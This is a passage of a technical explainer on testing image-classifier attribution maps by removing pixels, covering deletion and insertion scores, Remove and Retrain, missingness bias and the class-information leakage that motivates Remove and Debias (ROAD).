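# Remove and Debias (ROAD): testing feature attributions by removing pixels without misleading the classifier

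## What does it mean to test an explanation by removing pixels?

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) introduced Remove and Debias (ROAD), a procedure for testing explanations of image classifiers. These explanations are maps that mark which pixels mattered to a classifier's decision. ROAD removes the pixels that a map ranks highest or lowest, replaces them with noisy values interpolated from neighbouring pixels, and measures how often the classifier still gives the right label. Researchers had already used similar removal tests for several years. ROAD changes how the removed pixels are filled in and does not require training a new classifier.

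An image classifier is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "sheep". It predicts the class with the highest score. Most classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The network computes these numbers with millions of learned weights, but reading the weights does little to explain why a particular image got its label.

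A feature attribution method tries to explain a single prediction by giving each pixel a number for how much it mattered. These numbers form an attribution map, also called a saliency map, a sensitivity map or a heatmap. Such a map can help explain a classifier's mistake. In an example from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a widely used network, ResNet-50, detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The attribution map for "cow" was concentrated on the one black sheep, and *RISE* suggests that the training data contained too few black sheep.

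### The attribution methods

Seven methods come up again and again in the literature on removal tests.

- The input gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, that is, how far the score would move if the pixel changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to draw saliency maps.
- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, accumulates the gradient along a straight path from a reference image, usually all black, to the real image.
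- Guided Backprop, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, computes a gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero on the way.
- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, takes the grids of activations in the network's last convolutional layer, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score, and adds them up into one coarse map.
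- SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, adds random noise to the image many times over, computes a map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps.
- SmoothGrad-Squared squares each of those maps before averaging.
- VarGrad takes the variance of the maps across the noisy copies in place of their mean.

SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad each combine maps produced by a base method, such as the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop. Their definitions vary somewhat across papers. The version of SmoothGrad-Squared above, which squares the maps before averaging them, comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018). *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) averages first and then squares. A pixel whose gradient is strongly positive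 in half the noisy copies and strongly negative in the other half gets a high score under the first definition and a score near zero under the second.

Attribution methods can disagree sharply even on simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient method assigns the input an attribution of 0, although moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Integrated Gradients assigns it an attribution of 1. In general, its attributions add up to the difference between the output for the real image and the output for the reference image.

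### Faithfulness, and the missing answer key

When two methods give different maps for one prediction, we want to know which map is more faithful, meaning which better reflects what the classifier relied on. Some papers call this property fidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input.

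We have no correct answers to check an attribution map against. As Hooker and colleagues point out, if we already knew what was important to the model, we would have no reason to estimate it.

Human judgement is a poor substitute. In some datasets, people have drawn boxes around the objects, so one can count how often a map's top-scoring pixel falls inside the box. But a classifier may have learned to detect cars partly from the road under them, and Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a map which correctly marks the road would then score worse. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, similarly note that a map highlighting the whole of a handwritten 3 looks sensible to a person but does not explain the decision, because a 3 differs from an 8 partly in the strokes missing on the left. Visual appeal has the same weakness.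 Smilkov and colleagues judged their smoothed maps by eye, on a sample of 200 images, and they concede that the scattered specks in an unsmoothed gradient map might accurately show how the network decides.

Sundararajan and colleagues went further and gave up on empirical tests, because none they could think of could separate three possible causes of a bad score: a flaw in the model, a flaw in the attribution method, and artefacts of altering the image. They instead derived their method from axioms. Most researchers in the field kept testing, but the objection has never entirely disappeared.

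Faithfulness also may not be a single property. Shanklin and colleagues showed that any two of three published criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One of the three, comprehensiveness, measures how far the model's score drops when the selected features are removed. Another, sufficiency, measures how far it drops when only those features remain. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves such choices open, so anyone who runs a test has to justify the version it measures.

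### The removal test, step by step

Removal tests assume that if an attribution map correctly marks the pixels that mattered, removing those pixels should change the classifier's output more than removing others.

1. Compute the attribution map for an image and sort the pixels by their scores.
2. Pick a percentage k and cut the ranking there. The result is a mask, a yes-or-no pattern with a 1 for every pixel to remove and a 0 for every pixel to keep. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, so a mask at 10 percent marks about 5,018.
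3. Put new values in the place of the marked pixels. These values are the fill; papers also call them the imputation or the baseline.
4. Run the classifier on the altered image and record its output.
5. Raise k and repeat, which gives a curve of output against percentage removed. Rong and colleagues used 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70 and 90 percent.

Step 3 is unavoidable because the network needs a number at every position, so "removing" a pixel always means overwriting it. The most common choice is a fixed fill, a constant such as black or the average colour of the dataset. Other choices are random values or a blurred copy of the image. With any of these fills, the modified image may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the classifier's output may change for that reason alone.

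Step 2 uses only the order of the pixels, so two maps with very different numbers but the same ranking get the same result. Gradients can be negative, and the most negative pixel comes last in a signed ranking but may come first in a ranking by absolute value. Smilkov and colleagues found that taking absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, since a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce opposite signs. The choice makes no difference for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because squares and variances are never negative.

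The methods also produce masks of very different shapes. For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 grid of values, which has to be enlarged to the size of the image before the pixels can be ranked. The resulting mask consists of a few solid blobs. Gradient maps are noisy, so masks made from them look more like scattered dots.

Pixels can be removed in two orders. In most relevant first (MoRF), the highest-ranked pixels go first and a lower curve is better. The curve for a good map should drop steeply and then level out, because the evidence is already gone. In least relevant first (LeRF), the lowest-ranked pixels go first and a higher curve is better. The curve for a good map should stay nearly flat and fall only when removal reaches the pixels that matter. With a fixed fill, both curves start from the same intact image and end at the same blank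 one, so they can differ only in between. A random ranking serves as a baseline, and if a map does no better, the test provides no evidence that its ranking is informative.

MoRF and LeRF measure slightly different things. MoRF is close to comprehensiveness, and LeRF, which keeps the top-ranked pixels longest, is close to sufficiency. A method could be good at identifying irrelevant background but mediocre at ranking the pixels of the object. Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement between the two orders may not be desirable.

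### One image or a whole dataset

What to record in step 4 depends on whether the test evaluates one map or a method. For one image, researchers usually record how the probability of the originally predicted class falls as they remove pixels. For a dataset, they can remove the same percentage of pixels from every test image, using a separate mask for each, and record accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly. Researchers use the term local fidelity for a single image and global fidelity for a dataset. ROAD reports accuracy over a dataset.

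On a single image, accuracy is less sensitive than the class probability. If the probability of "goldfish" falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and no other class overtakes it, accuracy doesn't change. Over thousands of images, the changed predictions add up to a smooth curve, but that curve describes the attribution method on average and doesn't show whether the map for a particular image is any good. Accuracy is also measured against the true label, while the single-image test usually tracks the class the classifier originally predicted, even if that prediction was wrong.

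### Three scores

A curve is awkward to compare, so most tests reduce it to an area. An early example for colour photographs comes from Samek and colleagues, who generalised a procedure that flipped pixels of black-and-white images from one state to the other. The name pixel flipping has stuck to the whole approach. They rank square regions of 9 by 9 pixels and overwrite them in MoRF order with random values. The summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

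$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{j=0}^{L} \left[ f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(j)}) \right] \right\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score for the class, $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(j)}$ is the image with $j$ regions removed, $L$ is the number of removal steps, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. Each term is the drop in score so far, so a larger AOPC is better. The experiments stopped after 100 regions, about 15.7 percent of the image, because the main aim was to test whether a map ranks the most important regions correctly. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and repeated the random fill ten times. On one of the datasets, SUN397, gradient maps did worse than a random ordering of regions.

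Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion score, which is the area under the class-probability curve as the top-ranked pixels are removed. Their algorithm sets pixels to zero in batches until the image is entirely black. If the attribution map is faithful, the probability should drop sharply early on, so a smaller area is better.

The insertion score works in the opposite direction. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels from the highest ranked to the lowest, and measures the area under the rising probability curve. A higher score is better. The starting image is blurred rather than blank because pasting pixels onto a blank canvas creates sharp outlines that the classifier may treat as evidence, and blur softens them. Deletion uses a different fill because blurring turned out to remove too little information, since a good classifier can recover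 a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic of deletion. Suppose the probability of "goldfish" is 0.9 for the intact image and 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 after removal of 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the pixels. The trapezoid rule cuts the area into four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of its two edges:

$$0.25 \times (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.075) \approx 0.32$$

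A worse map of the same image might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.05, with an area of about 0.61. More than half of the first map's area of 0.32 comes from the first strip, so four steps are too coarse for real use. The published algorithm lets the user choose the number of pixels per step. For the first map, the AOPC formula averages the probability drops of 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85 and gives 0.55.

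Unlike AOPC, the deletion score does not measure the drop from the starting value. An image that the classifier labelled "goldfish" with a probability of only 0.4 will tend to have a small area under its curve even if the map is poor. Deletion scores are therefore safest for comparing maps made for the same images and the same classifier.

Scores on such different scales are hard to compare directly. To see whether two tests agree about a set of attribution methods, researchers rank the methods from best to worst under each test and compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and -1 when one is the reverse of the other.

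## Why can occlusion mislead, and does retraining the classifier cure it?

A removal test misleads if the classifier gets worse merely because the altered image differs from those it was trained on. Training makes a classifier accurate on new images only if they come from roughly the same distribution as the training images. A photograph with half its pixels painted black falls outside that distribution, so it is called an out-of-distribution input. The classifier still returns a score for every class, but the scores are hard to interpret.

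A fall in accuracy can therefore come from lost evidence, an unfamiliar image, or both. If accuracy drops from 77 to 40 percent, we can't tell from the curve how many of the 37 lost points come from each cause. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection against tests that score the original classifier on altered images.

Comparing a map with a random ranking doesn't fully cancel out the disturbance caused by masking, because masks of the same size can disturb the classifier by different amounts. A few solid blobs and thousands of scattered dots can cover the same number of pixels, but the dots create far more edges. The order of removal may matter too. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, removed the least relevant pixels first in their test. They cite earlier experiments by Srinivas and Fleuret, in which removing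 the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) was more prone to artefacts and a random ranking scored about as well as real attribution methods.

### When the fill becomes evidence

An unfamiliar image can push a classifier towards a particular wrong class, not just make it unsure. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of restoring pixels to a canvas of one constant colour. If the restored region is oval, the classifier may label it "balloon" with high probability. They call this spurious evidence. Their insertion score starts from a blurred image, which reduces this effect but does not eliminate it. They write that the aim in deletion is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible. That is an awkward aim for a test of explanations, because the mask's outline can also fool the classifier.

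Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, named the effect missingness bias, meaning errors that come from the "missing" regions of an image and not from what remains visible. In one example, they blacked out square patches of a flatworm photograph, choosing the most salient patches, the least salient or a random set. Black squares scattered over a picture look rather like a crossword, and ResNet-50 got the label wrong all three times, answering crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle and cliff dwelling.

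The bias can also favour an ordinary class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained a network to detect tumours in brain scans. It correctly predicted "tumor" on one scan, but switched to "healthy" after they blacked out irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans the errors also tended towards "healthy", even when the researchers did not black out the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

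Both groups measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class before and after removal. Let $p(c)$ be the share of intact images that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $q(c)$ the share of images it assigns to $c$ after random removals. Sridhar and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\text{missingness bias} = \sum_{c} q(c)\,\log\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}$$

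Suppose a classifier labels half of a set of intact scans healthy and half tumorous, but labels 90 percent healthy after pixels are removed. With logarithms to base 2, the bias is $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.53 bits. It would be zero if the shares had stayed equal. A bias of zero is only weak evidence that removal didn't mislead the classifier, since equal numbers of scans could have switched labels in each direction.

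### Blacking out patches and dropping them

Jain and colleagues measured the effect on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. They divided each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels (196 for a 224 by 224 image) and removed them step by step, either in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. For every network, they ranked the patches by salience using the saliency maps of a standard ResNet-50.

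The researchers mainly compared two networks of similar size. ResNet-50, with 26 million weights, is a convolutional network. It slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels, so its input cannot have holes, and the researchers blacked the patches out instead. ViT-S, with 22 million weights, is a vision transformer. It first cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. All later layers use self-attention, which relates tokens to one another and accepts any number of them. The researchers could therefore delete the tokens of unwanted patches before the first attention layer. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, and no fill is needed.

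When half the patches were blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions clustered in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, whereas on intact images they were spread about evenly over all classes. Its predictions also changed rapidly when the least salient patches were removed first. Those patches tend to be background, so lost evidence is an unlikely explanation. To see whether the new labels made sense, the researchers measured how close they were to the old ones in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meaning. By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's predictions had little to do with its content. ViT-S's predictions stayed evenly spread over the classes and often didn't change even with large parts of the image gone. When they did change, the new class was usually related to the old one.

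Changing the fill colour did not help. The dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image and a random colour for each pixel all gave much the same results as black. A blurred fill reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the researchers could still roughly guess the label of a completely blurred image. The pattern also held for other convolutional networks, including Inception-v3 and VGG-16.

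Dropping tokens explains only part of the transformer's advantage. When the researchers blacked out patches for both networks, ViT-S still did much better than ResNet-50 on all their measures, and dropping the tokens improved it further. Black patches can still affect transformers, as they did the brain-scan network of Sridhar and colleagues, which was also a vision transformer.

Patch dropping is also of little use when the mask consists of single pixels. Jain and colleagues drop a whole patch if the mask touches any part of it. A patch contains 256 pixels, so if a mask removes 10 percent of all pixels at random, the chance that a given patch loses none is $0.9^{256}$, about two in a trillion, and the rule would delete the entire image. Maps that rank individual pixels, such as those from gradient methods, need another remedy, as do all convolutional networks.

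The same researchers then ran a removal test of the kind this bias ought to spoil. They used maps from LIME, an attribution method that switches patches on and off at random many times (1,000 here) and fits a linear model to the classifier's scores; each patch's weight in that model is its attribution. They removed the top-ranked patches from ResNet-50's images according to four different maps:

- the LIME map for that very network
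- the LIME map for a ResNet-50 trained from a different random start
- the LIME map for ViT-S
- a random map.

All four maps flipped ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish an explanation of the network from noise. When tokens were dropped from ViT-S, its own map flipped predictions fastest, followed by the map for its twin. The ResNet-50 map and the random map flipped few predictions.

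LIME itself works by blacking out patches, so the ResNet-50 maps may have been bad before they were tested. The researchers computed LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the maps agreed with each other hardly more than random maps would. Bad maps and a bad test would produce the same result in this experiment, and both probably contributed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 trained on images that lacked half their patches, the network's own map did come out ahead.

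### Remove and Retrain

In 2018, Hooker and colleagues proposed the first thorough remedy, Remove and Retrain (ROAR). Altered images may mislead a classifier because it has never seen any, so ROAR trains a classifier on altered images. The procedure works as follows.

1. Train a classifier on the intact images and compute an attribution map for every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
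2. Choose a percentage t. In every image of both sets, replace the top-ranked t percent of pixels with the mean value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new classifier with the same architecture on the modified training set, starting from random weights.
4. Measure the new classifier's accuracy on the modified test set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 five times and average the results, because no two training runs give quite the same classifier.
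6. Go back to step 2 for the next percentage.

This is removal in MoRF order, so a lower accuracy means a better map. Write $x_t$ for an image after the removal of t percent of its pixels, $y$ for its true label, $f$ for the original classifier and $f_t$ for the one trained on the modified images. The ordinary test and ROAR then measure

$$P\big[f(x_t) = y\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\big[f_t(x_t) = y\big]$$

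and differ only in the classifier. The fixed fill is now far less of a problem, because $f_t$ has seen it in every training image and can learn to ignore it. Hooker and colleagues argue that no fill value is uninformative in itself; it becomes so only for a classifier that has learned to treat it that way.

They first checked the procedure on artificial data, where the right answer is known. Each data point has 16 features, generated by

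$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

and its label depends on whether $z$ is positive. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four entries, so only four features contain any trace of $z$. The term $\mathbf{d}\eta$ adds one large random disturbance to all 16 features in fixed proportions, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a small amount of further noise. The classifier is a linear model fitted by least squares. Hooker and colleagues tested the correct ranking, a random one and the worst possible one, which places the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the worst ranking, which made that ranking look good. Under ROAR it did not fall until 75 percent of the features had gone, exactly the point at which removal reaches the four informative ones.

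This is a clear success for ROAR, but the ordinary test's failure can be read differently. Suppose one feature equals the signal plus a disturbance, and a second equals the disturbance alone. The second contains no information about the label, yet a good linear model subtracts it from the first to recover the signal. Replacing the second with a constant brings the disturbance back, and accuracy falls. The 12 uninformative features in the artificial data have the same role, so the original model did rely on them. The ordinary test detected that reliance, while ROAR detected where the information about the label was.

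### What happened on photographs

The main experiments used ResNet-50 on three image datasets, which were ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images; Birdsnap, with 47,386 photographs of birds; and Food 101, with 75,750 photographs of dishes. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 rankings and removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the pixels. Two of the rankings, a random one and a Sobel filter that marks edges, did not depend on the classifier and served as controls.

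The random ranking best shows the size of the out-of-distribution problem. On intact ImageNet photographs, the classifier was right 76.68 percent of the time. After 90 percent of the pixels were removed at random, it was right 0.5 percent of the time. A new classifier, trained on images with the same proportion removed, reached 63.53 percent. The ordinary test would record a loss of 76 points, although the images still contained enough information for the new classifier to lose only 13.

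The other 63 points are not necessarily an artefact in every sense. The original classifier may have depended on fine textures that random removal destroys, and the new one may have learned to classify images without them. But the collapse in accuracy here does not show that the information was in the removed pixels.

The results for the attribution methods were just as surprising. The table gives accuracy after retraining, with the top-ranked 90 percent of pixels removed.

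| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Input gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (on the gradient) | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad (on the gradient) | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

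Removing the pixels ranked highest by the input gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Without retraining, all three methods had appeared to work. SmoothGrad did no better. On Food 101, after removing the 90 percent of pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad applied to the gradient, accuracy was still 83.14 percent, barely below that for intact photographs. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better than the random ranking, whichever base method they used.

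The paper states that the three base methods did worse than a random ranking at every percentage of pixels removed, but its full results contain small exceptions. At 10 percent, Guided Backprop beat the random ranking on all three datasets by 0.4 to 1.6 points.

Part of the poor results seems to come from ranking the attributions by signed value. Strongly negative pixels come last in such a ranking, so they make up much of what remains after 90 percent of the pixels are removed. If those pixels also lie on the object, the new classifier still has plenty of information about it. When Hooker and colleagues squared the maps before ranking, which puts strongly negative pixels near the top, all three base methods became slightly better than random, and Guided Backprop improved by 8.43 points at 90 percent removal. However, squaring alone falls far short of explaining the lead of SmoothGrad-Squared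 and VarGrad, and Hooker and colleagues left the reason for that lead open.

### What retraining costs

ROAR needs a new classifier for every combination of attribution method, percentage of pixels removed and repeat. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. Across both experiments, they produced 540 modified datasets and trained five classifiers on each, for a total of 2,700.

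Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four V100 graphics processors to train one ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At that speed, retraining to test a single attribution method at five percentages of removed pixels, with five repeats each, would take about 500 hours. They also timed ResNet-50 at 0.039 seconds for a batch of 128 images on one consumer graphics card. Running the original classifier on 50,000 altered test images would therefore take about 15 seconds per percentage, not counting the time to load and alter them.

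Attribution maps add further computation, because ROAR requires them for the training images as well as the test images. Hooker and colleagues averaged 15 noisy maps for SmoothGrad-Squared and used 25 gradient steps for Integrated Gradients. Combining the two methods takes 375 gradient computations per image, or roughly 480 million for the ImageNet training set.

Few groups have the computing power for this retraining. Khakzar and colleagues compared eight methods at five percentages with three repeats, which required 120 classifiers per dataset. They therefore left out ImageNet and used Birdsnap and CIFAR-10, a collection of images only 32 pixels wide. One of ROAD's two aims was to avoid this computation, and Rong and colleagues report savings of up to 99 percent.

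Sridhar and colleagues doubt that correcting the bias requires retraining. They left the classifier unchanged and fitted a linear correction to its class scores. On medical benchmarks, this reduced the bias about as well as remedies that take more computation, and sometimes better, so they suggest that the problem is often superficial. However, their correction is meant for producing explanations. They fit it so that the classifier's output for an altered image matches its output for the intact one, whereas in a removal test the output should change once the evidence is removed.

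### What a retrained score describes

Retraining takes more computation and also changes what the test measures. The attribution maps explain the original classifier, but the measured accuracy is that of a different classifier with the same architecture. Khakzar and colleagues describe ROAR as a test of whether the highlighted features are important over the entire dataset for a model to learn. This depends on both the data and the maps, and the original classifier affects it only through the maps.

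A classifier might recognise cows by the grass around them, and a faithful map would then mark the grass. ROAR removes the grass from every photograph and trains a new classifier, which learns to recognise cows by their bodies. Accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful map gets a poor score.

The example depends on the photographs containing two clues to the same label, either of which is enough. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If it doesn't fall, either the pixels were unimportant or the same information remains elsewhere. Accuracy may stay level until the last copy of a clue is removed and then drop abruptly, which is partly why they measure it at several percentages of pixels removed.

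Photographs are highly redundant: a random tenth of the pixels was enough for 63.53 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Neighbouring pixels are nearly copies of one another, which may put grainy attribution maps at a disadvantage. Khakzar and colleagues tested a grainy and a smooth version of their own attribution method. Both did well, but only the smooth version beat Grad-CAM. They suspect that grainy masks leave bits of each feature uncovered, from which the retrained classifier can still learn, while smooth masks cover the feature completely.

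One remedy is to recompute the map after each round of removal. Once the grass is gone and the new classifier relies on the cow's body, a new map would mark the body, and the next round would remove it. Hooker and colleagues considered this necessary for very simple models that ignore some of their inputs, but not for deep networks. Their experiments were also too large to allow it.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) introduced Recursive ROAR for text classifiers to reduce the problem of redundancy. After each retraining, it recomputes the importance of the remaining words and masks the next batch, while words already masked stay masked. A flat accuracy curve is then stronger evidence against the attribution method, because redundancy is less likely to explain it. Some redundancy can remain, because only masking one word at a time would be sure to remove it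 all, and that would require a new classifier for every word. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) kept the recomputed rankings but avoided repeated retraining by using a model that had already learned to handle masked text.

Despite these ambiguities and the computation it requires, ROAR has kept a good reputation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods and ways of evaluating them, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call it "one of the more defensible" criteria of faithfulness because it explicitly controls for distribution shift. The tests in their comparison that need less computation lack this control. They list distortion from unrealistic inputs as the main weakness of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and strong dependence on the fill as the main weakness of insertion and deletion. The main weakness they list for ROAR is the amount of computation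 it needs.

The results of Hooker and colleagues point to another problem. In the reverse experiment, Keep and Retrain, they kept the top-ranked pixels, removed the rest and trained new classifiers as before, so higher accuracy was better. On ImageNet, keeping the top 10 percent of pixels ranked by SmoothGrad-Squared on the gradient gave 63.25 percent accuracy, slightly less than keeping a random 10 percent, although the same method had been among the best at removal. Guided Backprop, which had failed at removal, gave 71.03 percent.

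On Birdsnap, when SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients ranked the pixels, a classifier retrained on only the highest-ranked tenth reached 65.36 percent accuracy, close to the 66.65 percent for intact photographs. The lowest-ranked tenth gave almost the same accuracy, 64.54 percent, while a random tenth gave about 38 percent. The sign of the attributions may explain some of this, since strongly positive and strongly negative pixels can both lie on the bird. But a retrained classifier can also learn from the mask itself, whose outline may reveal the bird whatever the remaining pixels contain.

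## How can the shape of the removed area give away the class?

If an attribution map marks a bird and a removal test paints the marked pixels grey, the photograph has a bird-shaped hole. None of the bird's pixels remain, but a person can still see what was there. A classifier retrained on thousands of such photographs can learn to recognise birds from the shape of the hole. Rong and colleagues call this leak through the mask's shape "class information leakage", and the "Debias" in Remove and Debias (ROAD) refers to it.

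Class information that leaks through the shape of the removed area keeps the retrained classifier's accuracy high. This makes a good map look bad when the most relevant pixels are removed first (MoRF), and it can make a worthless map look good when the least relevant are removed first (LeRF). In an extreme case from Rong and colleagues, a map ranks pixels so that removal starts at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other. The ranking is unrelated to which pixels mattered, but the map gets the best possible LeRF score because a retrained classifier can infer the class from where the pixels are missing.

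### Earlier warnings

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, used ROAR to test their own attribution method. They called ROAR an imperfect benchmark because the retrained model gains extra cues, "such as the positions of missing pixels". They did not measure how much these cues matter.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed how much information positions alone can convey. They studied explanation methods that train two networks together. A selector sees the whole image and picks a few pixels, and a predictor names the class from those pixels. With one such method, L2X, they limited the selector to a single pixel on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The predictor still named the right digit 96.0 percent of the time, compared with 97.8 percent for a network that saw the whole image.

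The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits. The selector had already classified the digit and encoded the class in the pixel's location, using, for example, one location for a 3 and another for an 8. This code needs only ten of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image.

Jethani and colleagues then gave the same selections to an evaluator they had trained on images with randomly removed pixels. The removed locations in those images had no relation to the digit, so the evaluator had no code to learn. Its accuracy was 11.4 percent, close to guessing. They warned that the retrained classifier in ROAR can learn such a code.

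Later work found gaps in EVAL-X, the random-removal remedy. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes deliberately encoded explanations of film reviews, built only from the model's predicted labels. With ten words or word pieces per review, these explanations reached 83.7 percent accuracy under EVAL-X, and longer ones matched the model's full 92.5 percent. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) proved in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* that neither ROAR nor EVAL-X ranks explanations without hidden codes above those with them.

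Masks from gradient-based attribution methods can reveal the class even though no selector is trained to encode it, because objects have characteristic shapes and positions. Rong and colleagues formalized this leakage and measured it for widely used methods.

### Bits and accuracy

Their account uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about the class $C$ of an image is its entropy:

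$$H(C) = -\sum_{c} p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

Two equally common classes give an entropy of 1 bit, and ten give about 3.32 bits. Mutual information is the average reduction in this uncertainty after we observe something else, such as an image $x$:

$$I(x;C) = H(C) - H(C \mid x)$$

Here $H(C \mid x)$ is the average uncertainty about the class that remains once the image is known. The mutual information is zero if the image is unrelated to the class, and equal to $H(C)$ if the image determines the class.

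Removal tests report accuracy, not bits, so Rong and colleagues needed a link between the two. For two equally common classes, the accuracy of the best possible classifier lies between two bounds:

$$\frac{I+1}{2} \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; H_2^{-1}(1-I)$$

Here $I$ is short for $I(x;C)$. The function $H_2(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$ is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities $a$ and $1-a$, and its inverse $H_2^{-1}$ returns the value of $a$ between 0.5 and 1.

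Both bounds follow from looking at one image at a time. The best classifier picks the more likely class and is right with some probability $a$, so the image provides $1 - H_2(a)$ bits. The average of $a$ over all images is the accuracy, and the average of $1 - H_2(a)$ is $I$. As $a$ increases from 0.5 to 1, $1 - H_2(a)$ rises from 0 to 1 along a curve that bends upwards.

- A curve that bends upwards lies below the straight line between its end points. That line is $2a - 1$, so $I \le 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$, which is the lower bound on accuracy.
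- The average height of such a curve is at least its height at the average $a$ (Jensen's inequality). Therefore $1 - H_2(\text{accuracy}) \le I$, which is the upper bound.

With half a bit of information, accuracy lies between 75 and about 89 percent. It is 75 percent if half the images reveal the class and the other half contain no information about it, because the classifier gets all of the first half and 50 percent of the second half right. It is about 89 percent if every image indicates the right class with that probability.

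More information therefore usually means higher accuracy, but not always. With 0.6 bits, accuracy can be as low as 80 percent, below the 89 percent possible with 0.5 bits. Rong and colleagues still use mutual information as a stand-in for accuracy, arguing that the two almost always rise together. The bounds alone do not prove this, and they apply only to two equally common classes.

### Separating the mask from the pixels

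Write $M$ for the mask and $x'$ for the image after removal and filling. A retrained classifier sees only $x'$, so its accuracy depends on $I(x';C)$. To find the mask's contribution, suppose that we receive both the filled image and the mask, one after the other. The total information about the class is the same in either order:

$$I(C;x') + I(C;M \mid x') = I(C;M) + I(C;x' \mid M)$$

The vertical bar means "given", so $I(C;M \mid x')$ is what the mask adds for someone who has already seen the filled image. Moving that term to the other side gives the decomposition of Rong and colleagues:

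$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{test outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

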